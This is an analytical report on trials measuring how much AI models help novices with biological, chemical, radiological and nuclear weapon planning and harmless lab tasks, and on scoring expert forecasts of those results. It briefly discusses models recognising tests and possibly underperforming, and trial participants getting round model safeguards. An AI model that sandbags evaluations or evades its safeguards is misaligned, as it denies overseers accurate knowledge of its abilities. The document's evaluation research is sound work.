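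The 4.16-fold gain in accuracy that Zhang and colleagues report is a ratio of odds. An accuracy of 5% means odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying these odds by 4.16 gives an accuracy of about 18%, which is 3.6 times as high as 5%. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 2.63 to 6.87, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

| Test | Internet only | With models | Experts without models |
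|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (VCT) | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Work with human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| Molecular biology | not given | 25.3% | 32.5% |

The novices had much more time per question than the experts, so the table doesn't show that a novice with a model knows more than a virologist. Ten people answered all the written questions. Thousands more answers from them would make the estimate for those ten more precise, but would provide little information about how other novices differ.

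On one of the eight sets, the models did not help. People with the internet alone scored 58% and those with models 53%, a difference that could be chance. Both groups had received the published paper that explained the method, but for the other sets they had to find the literature themselves. Zhang and colleagues suspect that providing the paper removed most of the models' advantage. If so, much of the models' help was finding and summarising the right source, and a forecaster should expect less uplift for a project that is already well documented in one place. But an accidental omission in the instructions and some refusals by the models also affected this set, so the evidence is weak. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* avoids "uplift" as its main term partly because the word presupposes an improvement that a trial may not find.

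The models had their normal safeguards, yet 89.6% of the participants with models gave no sign of difficulty in getting round them. This doesn't mean that 89.6% asked for something dangerous and got it, since some may never have met a refusal. (The published percentages fit a total of 77, which is more than the number of people in the trial, so some people probably count more than once.)

### Two laboratory trials

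In December 2025, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* reported a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein, a process that takes about three days. Five had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had only the internet. Three of the five people with the model succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, the totals were four with the model and three without it.

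If the model had no effect, chance would produce a first-attempt gap at least this favourable to the model about 26% of the time, and a gap like the final one half the time. The result is also hard to interpret because experts helped people who were stuck, probably benefiting the weaker group more. In an early version of the study, participants could talk to a model and show it the laboratory on video. It repeatedly gave instructions to press a red button on machines that had none, and most participants preferred to read text.

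The Los Alamos researchers argue that uplift studies shouldn't rely on significance tests at all, because people vary too much and the trials will always be small. They would rather record in detail where participants fail and how the model helps. This is a good way to learn why a model helps, but anyone estimating how many more people could make a weapon needs a number, which a detailed description of ten people can't provide.

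Active Site's trial was 15 times as large. Participants spent up to 39 sessions of four hours in a fully equipped laboratory. Four of the 77 people with access to AI models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, as did five of the 76 people without access (6.6%). The organisers and the forecasters they consulted had expected both rates to be far higher.

Models may have helped with the easiest core task, keeping a cell culture alive and growing. Of the people with models, 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, and the group with models finished about six days earlier on average. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance. It was significant among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, where 80% of those with models succeeded and 62% of those without. But Hong and colleagues tested four tasks separately, and four independent tests have a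 19% chance of producing at least one significant result even if models had no effect.

More than half of the internet group succeeded at this task without models or a colleague to teach them. Experts had expected it to be hard for beginners because people normally learn it from a colleague at the bench. The result supports the view of Jia and colleagues that novices can pick up some of this tacit knowledge quickly. But the other two core tasks were harder than expected, so the trial doesn't consistently support either side of that dispute.

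Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks combined. They estimated that a novice with AI is about 1.4 times as likely to complete a typical task as one without it, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For the three core tasks together, the estimate is 1.32. This is lower than the roughly 2.7 obtained by cubing 1.4, partly because success at one task is linked to success at the others. It is higher than the observed ratio of 0.79 because the model assumes that the tasks have something in common, so better results on the other tasks raise the estimate. That assumption is reasonable, but the researchers chose the analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so its results deserve less trust than those from an analysis fixed in advance.

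### What the trial could have missed

The power of a trial is the probability that it finds an effect of a given size if that effect is real. Suppose that 6.6% of novices succeed with only the internet and 23% with models, and that each group has 76 people. If there were no real difference and both groups succeeded at the average of these rates, 14.8%, the observed gap would still vary by chance, with a standard deviation of

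√(2 × 0.148 × 0.852 / 76) ≈ 5.8 percentage points.

To be significant at the 5% level, a gap must be at least 1.96 times the standard error expected if there were no real gap, or about 11.3 points. The real gap in this example is 16.4 points, and the observed gap would vary around it with a standard deviation of 5.6 points, so it would exceed 11.3 points about 82% of the time. Researchers usually aim for 80%, so a rise to roughly 23% is the smallest that this trial could reliably have detected.

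| Real success rate with models | Chance that the trial finds the difference | People needed per group for 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 13.2% (twice the baseline) | 27% | 320 |
| 16.6% (ten points higher) | 49% | 160 |
| 23% | 82% | 72 |

Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which checks only for an improvement and so requires a smaller gap. They calculated that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the success rate to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, which would raise it to about 17%. These figures are slightly more favourable than the table's, but the trial could still easily have missed a doubling.

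The middle row matches the ten-point rise in Righetti's capability threshold. A trial of this size would miss a rise that large about half the time, so a developer would be seriously mistaken to treat "no significant difference" as proof that a model was below such a threshold. The confidence interval for the ratio of the two groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models may have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it.

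The organisers had assumed that 18.8% of people would succeed without models and 40.4% with them. About 75 people per group are enough to detect a difference that large, but the trial lost statistical power because the tasks were too hard.

### Floors and ceilings

When nearly everyone in a trial fails, the result depends on a few people, a problem called a floor effect. In Active Site's trial, two more successes among participants with models would have put that group ahead of the internet group. The models could also have helped many participants go from hopeless to nearly competent without changing the number who finished.

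A task that is too easy limits how much uplift a trial can measure. At Los Alamos, three of the five people without a model eventually completed the task, so even a perfect model could have added only two more. The Los Alamos researchers recommend a task that almost nobody in the control group can complete. That leaves room to measure uplift, but Active Site's result shows the risk of making the task too hard. If the model helps only a little, almost nobody in either group will complete it.

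One remedy is to count partial progress. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and found that, for 21 of them, more people reached the step with models than without. They put the probability that models helped people get further at 81% to 96%, depending on the task. This is the best evidence in the trial that the models were useful. But these 21 results are not independent, because anyone who reached a late step had also passed the early ones. People who get further without finishing also haven't made anything. Their extra progress in eight weeks would matter if it led to success in twelve, but the trial did not test that.

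The Los Alamos researchers suggest dividing the work into separate segments and letting everyone attempt each one, even after failing the one before. Active Site's participants had to succeed with the cell culture before they could try to produce a harmless virus, so fewer people attempted the later task. With separate segments, researchers could estimate the success rate at every stage from the full group. The weakness is that the later results would include less capable people who would not get that far in a real project.

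### How much depends on the user

A trial measures what people achieve with a model, which may be far less than the model can do. On the molecular biology questions used by Zhang and colleagues, the best model working alone scored 49%. Novices who could consult it and several other models scored 25%, so they would have done better by copying its answers. In one test of difficult general questions, novices with models beat every model working alone, but some participants had found questions from that test online, so the result may be weak evidence that people and models do better together.

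The participants also found it hard to judge whether what they had been told was correct. When participants with models were completely certain of an answer, they were right about 45% of the time, compared with 35% for those without. A confident mistake that loses a mark in a written test can waste a week in a laboratory.

Active Site gave everyone four hours of training in using language models before the trial. Even so, 40% of the people with access to models never gave one a photograph of their work. METR notes that images can help with troubleshooting. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with access came to see the models as less helpful, while people without access became more convinced that a model would have helped.

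In Active Site's trial, people who used the models more, or uploaded more pictures, were not significantly more successful with the cell culture. Better users may still succeed more often in the long run. The organisers did not assign people to use the models more or less, and those who were struggling may have asked more questions, which would hide a benefit. A future trial could test this by randomly giving some participants weeks of training with the models instead of a few hours.

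Forecasters need to allow for this when they apply an old result to a later year. People are getting more practice with AI, and other companies keep building tools that make the models easier to use. A real attacker may also be more determined than a paid volunteer, and has more than eight weeks. But Active Site provided an equipped laboratory and didn't require participants to obtain the materials or hide from the police. The trial's success rates of 5% to 7% therefore don't estimate how many beginners could make a virus on their own.

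### Choosing the baseline

Most of these trials use the internet without AI as their baseline. This is useful for estimating how much more dangerous the world has become since 2022, but less useful for deciding whether to release another model. Because search engines are building AI into their results, researchers need a firewall to keep AI out of the baseline.

Reflection AI compared Beam with a baseline model, Kimi K3, which is also downloadable. Ten people used Beam and ten used Kimi K3. None had a scientific education, and they had five hours to write a plan for making a dangerous virus. An expert marked the plans against 14 criteria. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3.

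The averages are nearly meaningless. Nine of the ten people with Beam and eight of the ten with Kimi K3 scored zero, so the median was zero in both groups. One person with Kimi K3 scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Without that person, the group's average would have been 1.1.

Reflection AI admits that the sample was small and the difference not significant, and it uses the trial as only one piece of evidence. Yet it concludes that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors". The trial can't show this, because it had no group without a model. The person who scored 56 might have scored zero with a search engine, which would be a very large uplift for that person. Nine zeros out of ten are also not strong evidence that Beam is harmless, because they are compatible with anything from fewer than 1% to about 45% of such users scoring above zero.

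Reflection AI could have kept the comparison with Kimi K3 and added a third group with only internet access. Paying ten more people for five hours would have been a small expense for a company that trains large models.

### Amazon's threshold criteria

Amazon's researchers defined "material" uplift numerically before collecting their data, then tested a model before its release. They recruited 527 people with little scientific training for scenarios involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, although the published group sizes add up to 531. The participants played an attacker with a fixed budget and wrote a plan, which experts graded without knowing whether a model had been used.

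The trial distinguished between making a plan and improving one:

- Some participants wrote a plan with the model on the first day. The researchers compared these plans with those of people who had only the internet.
- Others wrote a plan with only the internet on the first day and revised it with the model on the second. The researchers compared each person's two versions.

Uplift counted as material only if the plans improved on at least one measure, such as accuracy or the estimated chance of success, in both comparisons. Each improvement had to be statistically significant after correcting for the number of measures, and at least a tenth of the scale, or ten points on a score from 0% to 100%. The minimum size matters because, in a very large trial, a difference too small to care about can still be statistically significant.

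| Type of weapon | Material uplift | Assisted plans with expert-level instruction | Experts' estimate that an assisted plan would deliver the weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | not confirmed | 69% | 11% |
| Biological | not confirmed | 19% | 7% |
| Radiological | confirmed | 68% | 23% |
| Nuclear | not confirmed | 26% | 8% |

The researchers confirmed uplift only for radiological weapons. Amazon then trained the model on examples of such misuse and changed its filters. In a repeat of the test, the model no longer met the criteria. The nuclear result does not measure uplift for building a bomb, because participants in that scenario planned how to obtain and smuggle nuclear material.

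All four weapon types passed a separate criterion, which required experts to rate the instruction in at least 10% of the assisted plans as equal to that of a teacher with a doctorate. The rate was slightly higher for chemical weapons than for radiological ones, but the researchers found material uplift only for the radiological ones. Expert-level explanations are evidently a poor predictor of whether people write better plans.

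It is less clear that the test should require uplift in both comparisons. A model that helped beginners write good plans from scratch but could not improve an existing plan would fail, although it might be dangerous. For at least one type of weapon, the two comparisons showed significant changes in opposite directions. However, the requirement guards against a flaw in the design. No group revised its plan on the second day with only the internet, so some of the improvement in the revised plans may have come from an extra day's work. A fourth group that did this could have separated the model's effect from that of the extra day and made a looser rule possible.

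A result of "not confirmed" is also consistent with some uplift. For biological weapons, 49 people planned with the model from the start and 90 planned without it. If the researchers had made 20 comparisons (an invented number), the usual correction would reduce how often chance alone could produce a qualifying gap from once in 20 tests to once in 400. The smallest effect they would detect four times in five would then rise from about 0.5 to about 0.7 standard deviations. Strict rules therefore protect a developer from false alarms but make moderate effects easier to miss.

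### Why planning and laboratory trials disagree

Chan and colleagues compare the trials by Zhang's and Hong's teams and suggest that models may help much more with digital work than with physical work. This is plausible. A language model can write most of a plan for a participant to hand in, and Zhang's team found that the answers of people with models were longer and resembled the models' own style. A participant who has to produce a living cell culture must still do the lab work.

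But these trials differ in other ways that would make planning look easier to improve. Graders give partial marks for a plan, while Active Site's main outcome counted only people who completed all three core tasks. When Hong and colleagues counted steps, their result looked more like those of the planning trials. The internet group in a planning trial also has only a few hours or days to find what the model can supply in minutes. Over eight weeks, an internet group can watch videos, make mistakes and catch up, so a model that mainly saves time will seem less important.

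The results may disagree less than they seem to, because Anthropic's ratio of 2.53 for Opus 4 lies inside Active Site's interval of 0.74 to 2.62 for a typical task. The two figures measure different things, but the laboratory result doesn't rule out an effect of that size. The planning trials also disagree with each other, since RAND, OpenAI and, for biology, Amazon did not confirm any uplift. Better models can explain why Anthropic found more uplift in 2025 than RAND did in 2023, but not why Amazon's later study found less in biology. Amazon may have tested a weaker model, and its rule was stricter.

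Laboratory results can also help check experts' ratings of plans. Amazon's experts gave the average assisted biological plan, with a budget of $7,500, a 7% chance of delivering the weapon. In Active Site's trial, only 5% to 7% of participants completed three harmless tasks, in a laboratory they did not have to pay for. The agents in the two studies may differ in difficulty, so the comparison does not prove that the experts' ratings were too high, but it suggests that experts who read a plan underestimate what can go wrong when a beginner carries it out. Forecasters should therefore not use such ratings as the chance of success in a risk calculation.

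### Trials with 2026 models

A few published trials involve models from 2026, and they all concern planning. Besides Reflection AI's, they include two that Anthropic ran with Claude Mythos Preview, one on virology procedures and one on scenarios of a biological catastrophe. *Section 2*, a summary of the company's safety evaluations, reports that people using Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical mistakes in their virology procedures, compared with 5.6 for people using Opus 4.5 and 6.6 for people using Opus 4.6. No one produced a complete procedure. In the other trial, the graders found no plan that had gained much from the model's help and was also likely to succeed.

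One critical mistake can be enough to make a procedure fail, so the chance of success may have stayed close to zero despite the fall to 4.3 mistakes. It may also rise suddenly if later models remove the last few mistakes. If mistakes occur independently and the number in each procedure follows a Poisson distribution, the standard pattern for such counts, then about one procedure in 700 would have none at an average of 6.6 mistakes. At 4.3 the figure would be one in 70, and at 1 more than one in three. Opus 4.6 did worse than the older Opus 4.5, so the trend isn't steady enough to predict when such a rise might happen.

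No laboratory trial of novices with 2026 models appears to have been published by early October 2026. Reflection AI says it is in the early stages of running some. Active Site's participants received newer models during the trial, but they got the last one only in the final week. In METR's account of the trial, one of its senior authors says that companies often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, while preparing and running this trial took four people more than a year. He proposes running a laboratory trial about every six months, separate from any particular release, to check how useful the faster tests of models are.

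Money is a smaller obstacle than finding people who can organise such a trial. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million to develop the VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Most of the cost is fixed, so testing one more model with the same participants adds little.

Trials with skilled teams would be even harder to run. Experts are difficult to recruit, and when the task is to invent something new, the organisers can't check whether a participant has reproduced a known result. The published laboratory trials therefore cover only novices and harmless biological work. There is no comparable trial for chemical weapons.

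## Scoring the forecasts that have come due

Few expert forecasts about AI and biology can be checked yet, but in two cases researchers asked a panel for predictions and measured the result within months. One panel expected models to take years longer to match virologists on a written test than they actually took. The other expected models to help novices in the laboratory much more than they did.

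### When models would match virologists

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 panel, whose risk estimates appear above, also predicted when AI would reach various abilities. The median respondent expected a model to outperform the best of five teams of virologists on the VCT, the virology troubleshooting test, after 2030. The institute then worked with SecureBio to compare models with the teams, and found that OpenAI's o3 already matched the best team by April 2025. The superforecasters were no better than the experts at predicting this.

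A median date means that the event is as likely to happen before it as after it, so an early arrival is not in itself a bad miss. How bad the miss is depends on how likely the forecaster thought such an early arrival was. If someone's median was six years away and they thought the chance was the same every year, that chance would be about 11% a year, or 4% for the first four months. Someone who expected scores to climb steadily would have put the early chance even lower, because a steady climb takes time to reach the top team's level, so o3's result was a surprise on either view.

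The institute compared the models with the teams only after the panel had answered, so the forecasters had to guess how well virologists would do as well as how fast models would improve. Some may have given too late a date because they expected too much of the virologists, even if they were right about the models.

Most respondents also expected the abilities in the survey to arrive between 2030 and 2040, so a check in 2025 could identify forecasts that were too slow but not those that will turn out to be too fast. The institute thinks models had probably reached a second ability by then, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats. If each of the 13 abilities in the survey had an independent 4% chance of arriving that early, two or more would do so about 9% of the time. But the abilities are not independent, since one good model can pass several tests, so the two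 early arrivals count as less than two separate surprises.

### What forecasters expected of the laboratory trial

In August 2025, while Active Site's trial with novices was still running, the organisers asked the institute to collect forecasts of the result. Parry and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. They asked what percentage of the novices with models, and what percentage of those without, would complete all three core tasks. The available models included o3, which had matched the best team of virologists.

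| | Internet only | With models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| All 77 forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Organisers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The median biosecurity expert's forecasts fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. All these medians were too high, but the panel was clearly wrong only about the group with models. If the internet group's true success rate had been 12%, as the median forecaster predicted, five or fewer of its 76 members would still have succeeded about 9% of the time, so that forecast is compatible with the result. For the group with models, the predicted rate of 27% would produce four or fewer successes among 77 people about once in a million trials. Even the superforecasters' 16% would do so only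 about once in 280.

Dropouts don't explain the forecasting error. The trial counted people who left early as failures, which a forecaster might not have expected. But 64 people in each group attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, and even their success rates were at most 8% without models and 6% with them.

### How a quantile score works

A quantile is a value that the forecaster expects the outcome to fall below with a stated probability. The median is the 50% quantile, and the low figure in a 90% range is the 5% quantile. A quantile score gives each of these a penalty based on its distance from the outcome:

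- if the outcome is higher than the quantile, the distance is multiplied by the quantile's probability;
- if the outcome is lower, the distance is multiplied by one minus that probability.

For a median, both multipliers are 0.5, so the penalty is half the distance. The outcome for the group with models was 5.2%, which gives these penalties:

- superforecasters: (16 − 5.2) / 2 = 5.4 points;
- all forecasters: (27 − 5.2) / 2 = 10.9 points;
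- virologists: (40 − 5.2) / 2 = 17.4 points.

For the internet group, the same sum gives 0.7 points for the superforecasters, 2.7 for all forecasters and 11.7 for the virologists. Lower is better, so the superforecasters win both times. (These are the scores of each group's median. Individual members may have done much better or worse.)

The unequal multipliers for the other quantiles reward honesty. A forecaster who believes there is a 5% chance that the outcome is below 10% might consider reporting 11% as the low figure instead. This would improve the score by 0.05 points in the 95% of cases where the outcome is higher, and worsen it by 0.95 points in the other 5%. On average these changes cancel out, so the forecaster gains nothing by moving away from the honest answer. Scoring rules are called proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe.

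The rule also rewards a range that is wide enough but no wider. Here are three invented forecasters with the same median for the group with models:

| 5% quantile, median, 95% quantile | Penalties | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, 27%, 50% | 4.6 + 10.9 + 2.2 | 17.7 |
| 2%, 27%, 80% | 0.2 + 10.9 + 3.7 | 14.8 |
| 0%, 27%, 100% | 0.3 + 10.9 + 4.7 | 15.9 |

The first forecaster scores worst because the outcome fell outside the range. The third forecaster's range was certain to include the outcome, but it loses points for being too wide to be useful.

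Parry and colleagues ranked the 77 forecasters by s-score, a type of quantile score. None of the 17 virologists placed in the top fifth (15 forecasters), which would happen about 1.5% of the time if the ranking were random. Parry and colleagues say the one-fifth cutoff was arbitrary, but this is fairly good evidence that the virologists did worse than the other forecasters on this trial.

The result is weaker evidence that the virologists are worse forecasters in general. Everyone was predicting the same trial, and because the novices did badly, forecasters who expected less of them scored better. On the main question about the group with models, the virologists' median would have been more accurate than the superforecasters' if more than 28% of the novices had succeeded. We would need several trials, with both good and bad results, to distinguish skill from a habit of giving low numbers.

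### When the virologists come out ahead

The ranking also depends on what we score. We can use each group's two forecasts to work out how much it expected the models to help. The virologists' medians imply that a novice with models is 1.3 times as likely to succeed as one without, while the superforecasters' medians imply a ratio of 2.0. The observed ratio was 0.8, so the virologists were closer on this measure, even though they had badly overestimated how likely novices were to succeed.

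The superforecasters are also closer if we subtract instead of dividing. They expected the models to add eight percentage points and the virologists expected ten, whereas the group with models did 1.4 points worse.

A ratio of medians is only a rough guide to what the members of a group believed, because the two medians may come from different people. Suppose three virologists gave these forecasts:

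- 10% without models and 40% with them, a ratio of 4;
- 30% and 90%, a ratio of 3;
- 35% and 38%, a ratio of 1.1.

The medians are 30% and 40%, a ratio of 1.3, yet two of the three forecasters expected the models to at least triple the success rate. To learn what forecasters think about uplift, organisers should calculate each person's ratio first and then take the median.

The trial's outcome is also too uncertain to show which group better estimated how much the models multiply a novice's chances. In the pooled analysis by Hong and colleagues, the ratio for the core tasks was 1.32, almost exactly the virologists' figure. But the 95% credible interval, from 0.69 to 2.35, also contains the superforecasters' 2.0 and the whole panel's 2.3. The trial does show that everyone expected too many novices with models to finish.

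This matters when a risk analyst already has a figure for unaided novices and only needs to know how much to multiply it by. An expert who scored very poorly on the success rates may still be a good source for the ratio.

### How firm are the differences between the groups?

When Parry and colleagues compared the virologists with everyone else, they found p = 0.065 for the group with models and p = 0.179 for the internet group. When they compared the superforecasters with all the experts, the values were 0.239 and 0.727, respectively. None of these differences is significant at the usual 5% level.

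These were t-tests, which compare means, so the last figure can look odd next to the median forecasts for the internet group, which were 8.2% among superforecasters and 20% among experts. A few superforecasters with very high answers could have pulled their mean close to the experts' without changing the median.

Parry and colleagues also used a bootstrap, in which a computer draws thousands of new panels from the real one, picking some people more than once and leaving others out. In more than 75% of these panels, the superforecasters had the lowest medians for both groups of novices, followed by the biosecurity experts and then the virologists. Parry and colleagues call this order robust, which seems too strong if it changed in up to a quarter of the panels, though they also warn that one noisy result doesn't allow definitive conclusions.

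The first survey about the trial may not have shown the superforecasters at their best, because the forecasters had not yet seen each other's answers. *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment's critique of a different study by the institute, argues that discussion and updating are essential to how superforecasters work, and that teams consistently outperform individuals. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest in making this argument, but the argument is reasonable. However, discussion might have helped the virologists even more, since their forecasts were further from the result.

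The virologists, who know laboratory work best, overestimated the novices most, perhaps because they were drawing on their experience of beginners who have a supervisor and a written procedure. The novices in the trial had neither, which made their situation much harder.

### Do experts underrate test scores and overrate practical help?

The two cases suggest that experts underestimate how fast models improve on tests and overestimate how much a model with high scores helps someone do practical work. o3 illustrates both errors, since it reached the virologists' level years earlier than forecast and was then one of the models that failed to produce a clear gain in the laboratory. Parry and colleagues also note that test scores have been outpacing most forecasters' near-term expectations. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, novices did much better on written biology questions when they used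 models, so beginners evidently can benefit from models on tasks done entirely on a screen.

But the two panels answered different questions, so nobody is known to have made both mistakes. A forecaster who was too slow about o3 may have been right about the novices. If errors were equally likely in either direction, two cases would fit this explanation by chance one time in four, and it is easy to find an explanation for two results after seeing them.

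Another possible explanation is that experts overestimate people's abilities. This would lead them to expect virologists to stay ahead of models for longer and more novices to succeed in the lab. The virologists' forecasts fit this explanation particularly well, since they were 23 points too high even for novices working without models.

Forecasters may also have overestimated the chance that a series of steps will all succeed, as discussed earlier. If the three core tasks were unrelated, about 65% of novices would have to succeed at each for 27% to complete all three. According to Active Site, 69% of the people with models managed the cell culture, but only 16% succeeded at assembling DNA and 18% at producing a harmless virus. A forecaster could have been right about the cell culture and roughly right about how much the models help, and still have given far too high a figure for completing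 all three tasks.

The problem may not be specific to AI. Hong and colleagues cite research showing that forecasters, on average, overestimate the effects of treatments in social science experiments. If people usually expect a new treatment to work better than it does, we can learn little from the trial about their views on language models in particular.

Beginners without models found the cell culture task easier than experts had expected. If experts simply tended to underestimate the difficulty of laboratory work, they should have been too optimistic about that task as well.

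The reanalysis by Rodriguez and colleagues complicates the idea of a gap between tests and practice. Before assembling any DNA, the novices had to choose the right materials and method, which they could do entirely on a computer. Of the 60 people with models who requested materials, 56 were recorded as choosing correctly. Only 12 succeeded, so most seemed to have failed for lack of practical skill. But many had requested several materials, only some of which were right. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the laboratory notebooks and found that only 29 people had ended up using a combination and method that could have worked. The success rate for the practical part may therefore have been as high as 12 out of 29 (41%), rather than 12 out of 56 (21%).

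So some of the shortfall came from a task much more like a written test than bench work. The models often gave wrong advice on this task despite their high scores on existing tests.

Bad advice at this one step can explain only part of the forecasting error. If all 60 people had chosen correctly and 41% of them had then succeeded, 25 would have assembled the DNA instead of 12. Four of the actual 12 completed all three core tasks. If a third of the 25 had also done so, about eight of the 77 people with models would have finished, or 11%. This rough estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly were probably more capable than those who didn't. It is about twice the observed rate but still far below the 27% that the median forecaster expected.

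Two surprising results don't show how often experts are wrong about AI and biology, because researchers tend to test questions on which opinion is uncertain, and those are also the most likely to produce surprises. In METR's account, Luca Righetti says that he and Active Site ran the trial because it was unclear how much scores like o3's translated into help for novices. The two results also provide no direct evidence about forecasts for skilled teams or for chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

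### What the forecasters changed

Parry and colleagues repeated their survey after revealing the result. Of the 65 forecasters who answered, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2% overall, and from 0.18% to 0.10% among the 15 best-scoring forecasters.

This is a small change for people who had expected five times as many novices to succeed with models as actually did. They cut their estimates of novices' ability to make a virus from start to finish by much more. There are sensible reasons for the difference, since the outbreak could begin with a laboratory accident or a trained scientist, and models in 2028 will be better than those of 2025.

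The forecasters' answers about imagined repeats of the trial, given earlier, show roughly how much of the risk they connect with novices. If that part of the risk rises in proportion to novices' success and the rest stays the same, it must be about a third of the original risk for a fivefold gain to raise the total from 0.3% to 0.7%. The panel's answer for a 50% success rate, 1.3%, implies nearly the same share. This is close to Righetti's calculation, in which people without doctorates in laboratory biology account for about 30% of the risk before AI. The agreement is encouraging but may be a coincidence, because medians from a panel don't have to be consistent in the way one person's beliefs do.

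The forecasters also predicted the results if the trial were repeated in 2026 or 2030. Their median forecast for the group with models was 7% for 2026 and 11% for 2030. The middle half of the 2026 forecasts ranged only from 6% to 7.5%.

That narrow range measures how closely the forecasters agreed, and a real result would vary much more. In another group of 77 people, five successes is the only result between 6% and 7.5%, and it would occur only 18% of the time if the true success rate were exactly 7%. To learn how uncertain the forecasters are, organisers should ask each of them for a range.

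The forecast for 2026 may also be too low. The forecasters made it before Rodriguez and colleagues reported that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants. The rough estimate of 11% for a group with better advice on materials is as high as the panel's forecast for 2030. But that estimate was generous, and newer models may make different mistakes.

### Forecasts still waiting for an outcome

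The 7% forecast for 2026 has no score yet, although Active Site says it is committed to repeating the study. If the true rate is 7%, a group of 77 would produce ten or more successes (at least 13%) only about 4% of the time, so a result that high would be good evidence that the forecasters underestimated the models. A result of 8% or 9% would be too close to 7% to tell.

The forecasts of an outbreak in 2028 will come due at the end of that year. The 2025 panel's conditional forecast of 1.5% now applies, because AI has met the condition. We can compare it with the later panel's 0.2% if we ignore the small difference in how the two surveys defined an outbreak.

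For an event that either happens or doesn't, a common proper scoring rule is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If there is no outbreak in 2028, the scores will be:

- 0.015² = 0.000225 for the forecast of 1.5%;
- 0.002² = 0.000004 for the forecast of 0.2%.

In a year without an outbreak, the lower forecast would score better by 0.000221 points. If there is an outbreak, the higher forecast would score better by about 0.026 points, with 0.970 against 0.996 (lower scores are better). The lower forecast would take nearly 120 years without an outbreak to make up that difference.

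## Correcting estimates for errors in both directions

Outcomes arrive too slowly to correct most estimates of risk, so evaluators have to look for errors in the evidence. A test can miss an ability that users later discover, which makes the estimate too low. It can also give credit for an ability that would be of little use to an attacker, which makes the estimate too high. An evaluator who looks only for errors that make the estimate too low will bias it upward, and vice versa, even if each correction is sound.

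### Abilities that a test missed

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities. It recommends testing each model with and without its safeguards, because refusals can hide what a model can do. But the extra training that removes refusals can also make a model less capable. In one OpenAI report, the version with safeguards scored higher on two of the tests. An evaluator with both scores should use the higher one.

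Some developers train a model to lose dangerous knowledge, but McCaslin and colleagues warn that an attacker may be able to recover it. A low score after such training is therefore less reassuring than one from a model that never had the knowledge.

Capability elicitation is the work evaluators do to get a model's best performance. They can write better instructions, add software tools, allow more computing time or let the model try several times. If they do too little, they will underestimate the model's ability. For example, if a model solves a problem in 20% of independent attempts, its chance of at least one success in five is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. The 67% figure applies to a user who can recognise the correct answer, and the 20% figure to a user who can't. Evaluators should report both, along with the effort they made. If the score was still rising when they ran out of time, it is only a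 lower limit on the model's ability.

Elicitation can also be too thorough for the question being studied. If specialist engineers spend weeks building tools around a model, the result shows what a skilled team could get from it. A beginner would get as much only if someone published the tools.

Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous abilities could go undetected before release because models increasingly recognise tests. Evaluators can look for gaps that are hard to explain, such as good results on harmless virology but poor results on closely related questions that sound dangerous. They can also briefly train the model on similar tasks. If its score then jumps, it probably had the ability already. Neither sign proves that the model was underperforming, because keeping dangerous material out of the training data would produce the same kind of gap. An evaluator who can't tell which explanation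 is correct should not treat the low score as reassuring.

Retraining a model can also hide an ability. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Amazon retrained a model after a trial found uplift. If a developer repeats the test with the same scenarios after retraining, a pass may show only that the model now handles those scenarios safely. Testing the model on new scenarios would show whether the retraining works more widely.

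Even a thorough test becomes outdated. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to predict how much a model's performance will improve over the next three to six months as tools and techniques get better. For models that anyone can download, they ask for predictions covering 12 to 24 months, since a developer can't take back copies people have already made. An estimate should therefore include the names of the models it is based on and a review date.

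### Results that look more dangerous than they are

A model's score of 60% means little until we know how people do on the same test. But the human baseline can be too low, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is. The experts may have had too little time, no access to their usual resources or no reason to try hard. McCaslin and colleagues therefore ask developers to report how long people had, what they could use and how the organisers motivated them.

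People and models should also take the same version of a test. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, examined Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. When they added experts' scores, Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. Leaving out these scores had made the model look less capable. However, they note that the VCT comparison favoured Gemini, because the experts took the usual all-or-nothing version while Gemini only had to choose one answer.

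Graders who know which answers came from a model may mark them more generously or more harshly, so they should work blind, as Amazon's graders did. Amazon's organisers also called in another expert when two graders' scores differed by three or more points on an 11-point scale. Blinding may still fail if answers written with a model have a recognisable style, as Zhang's team found in its trial. Organisers can test whether blinding worked by asking graders to guess which group produced each answer. Automatic graders need a different check, because research cited by McCaslin and colleagues found that they give higher scores to models from their own family.

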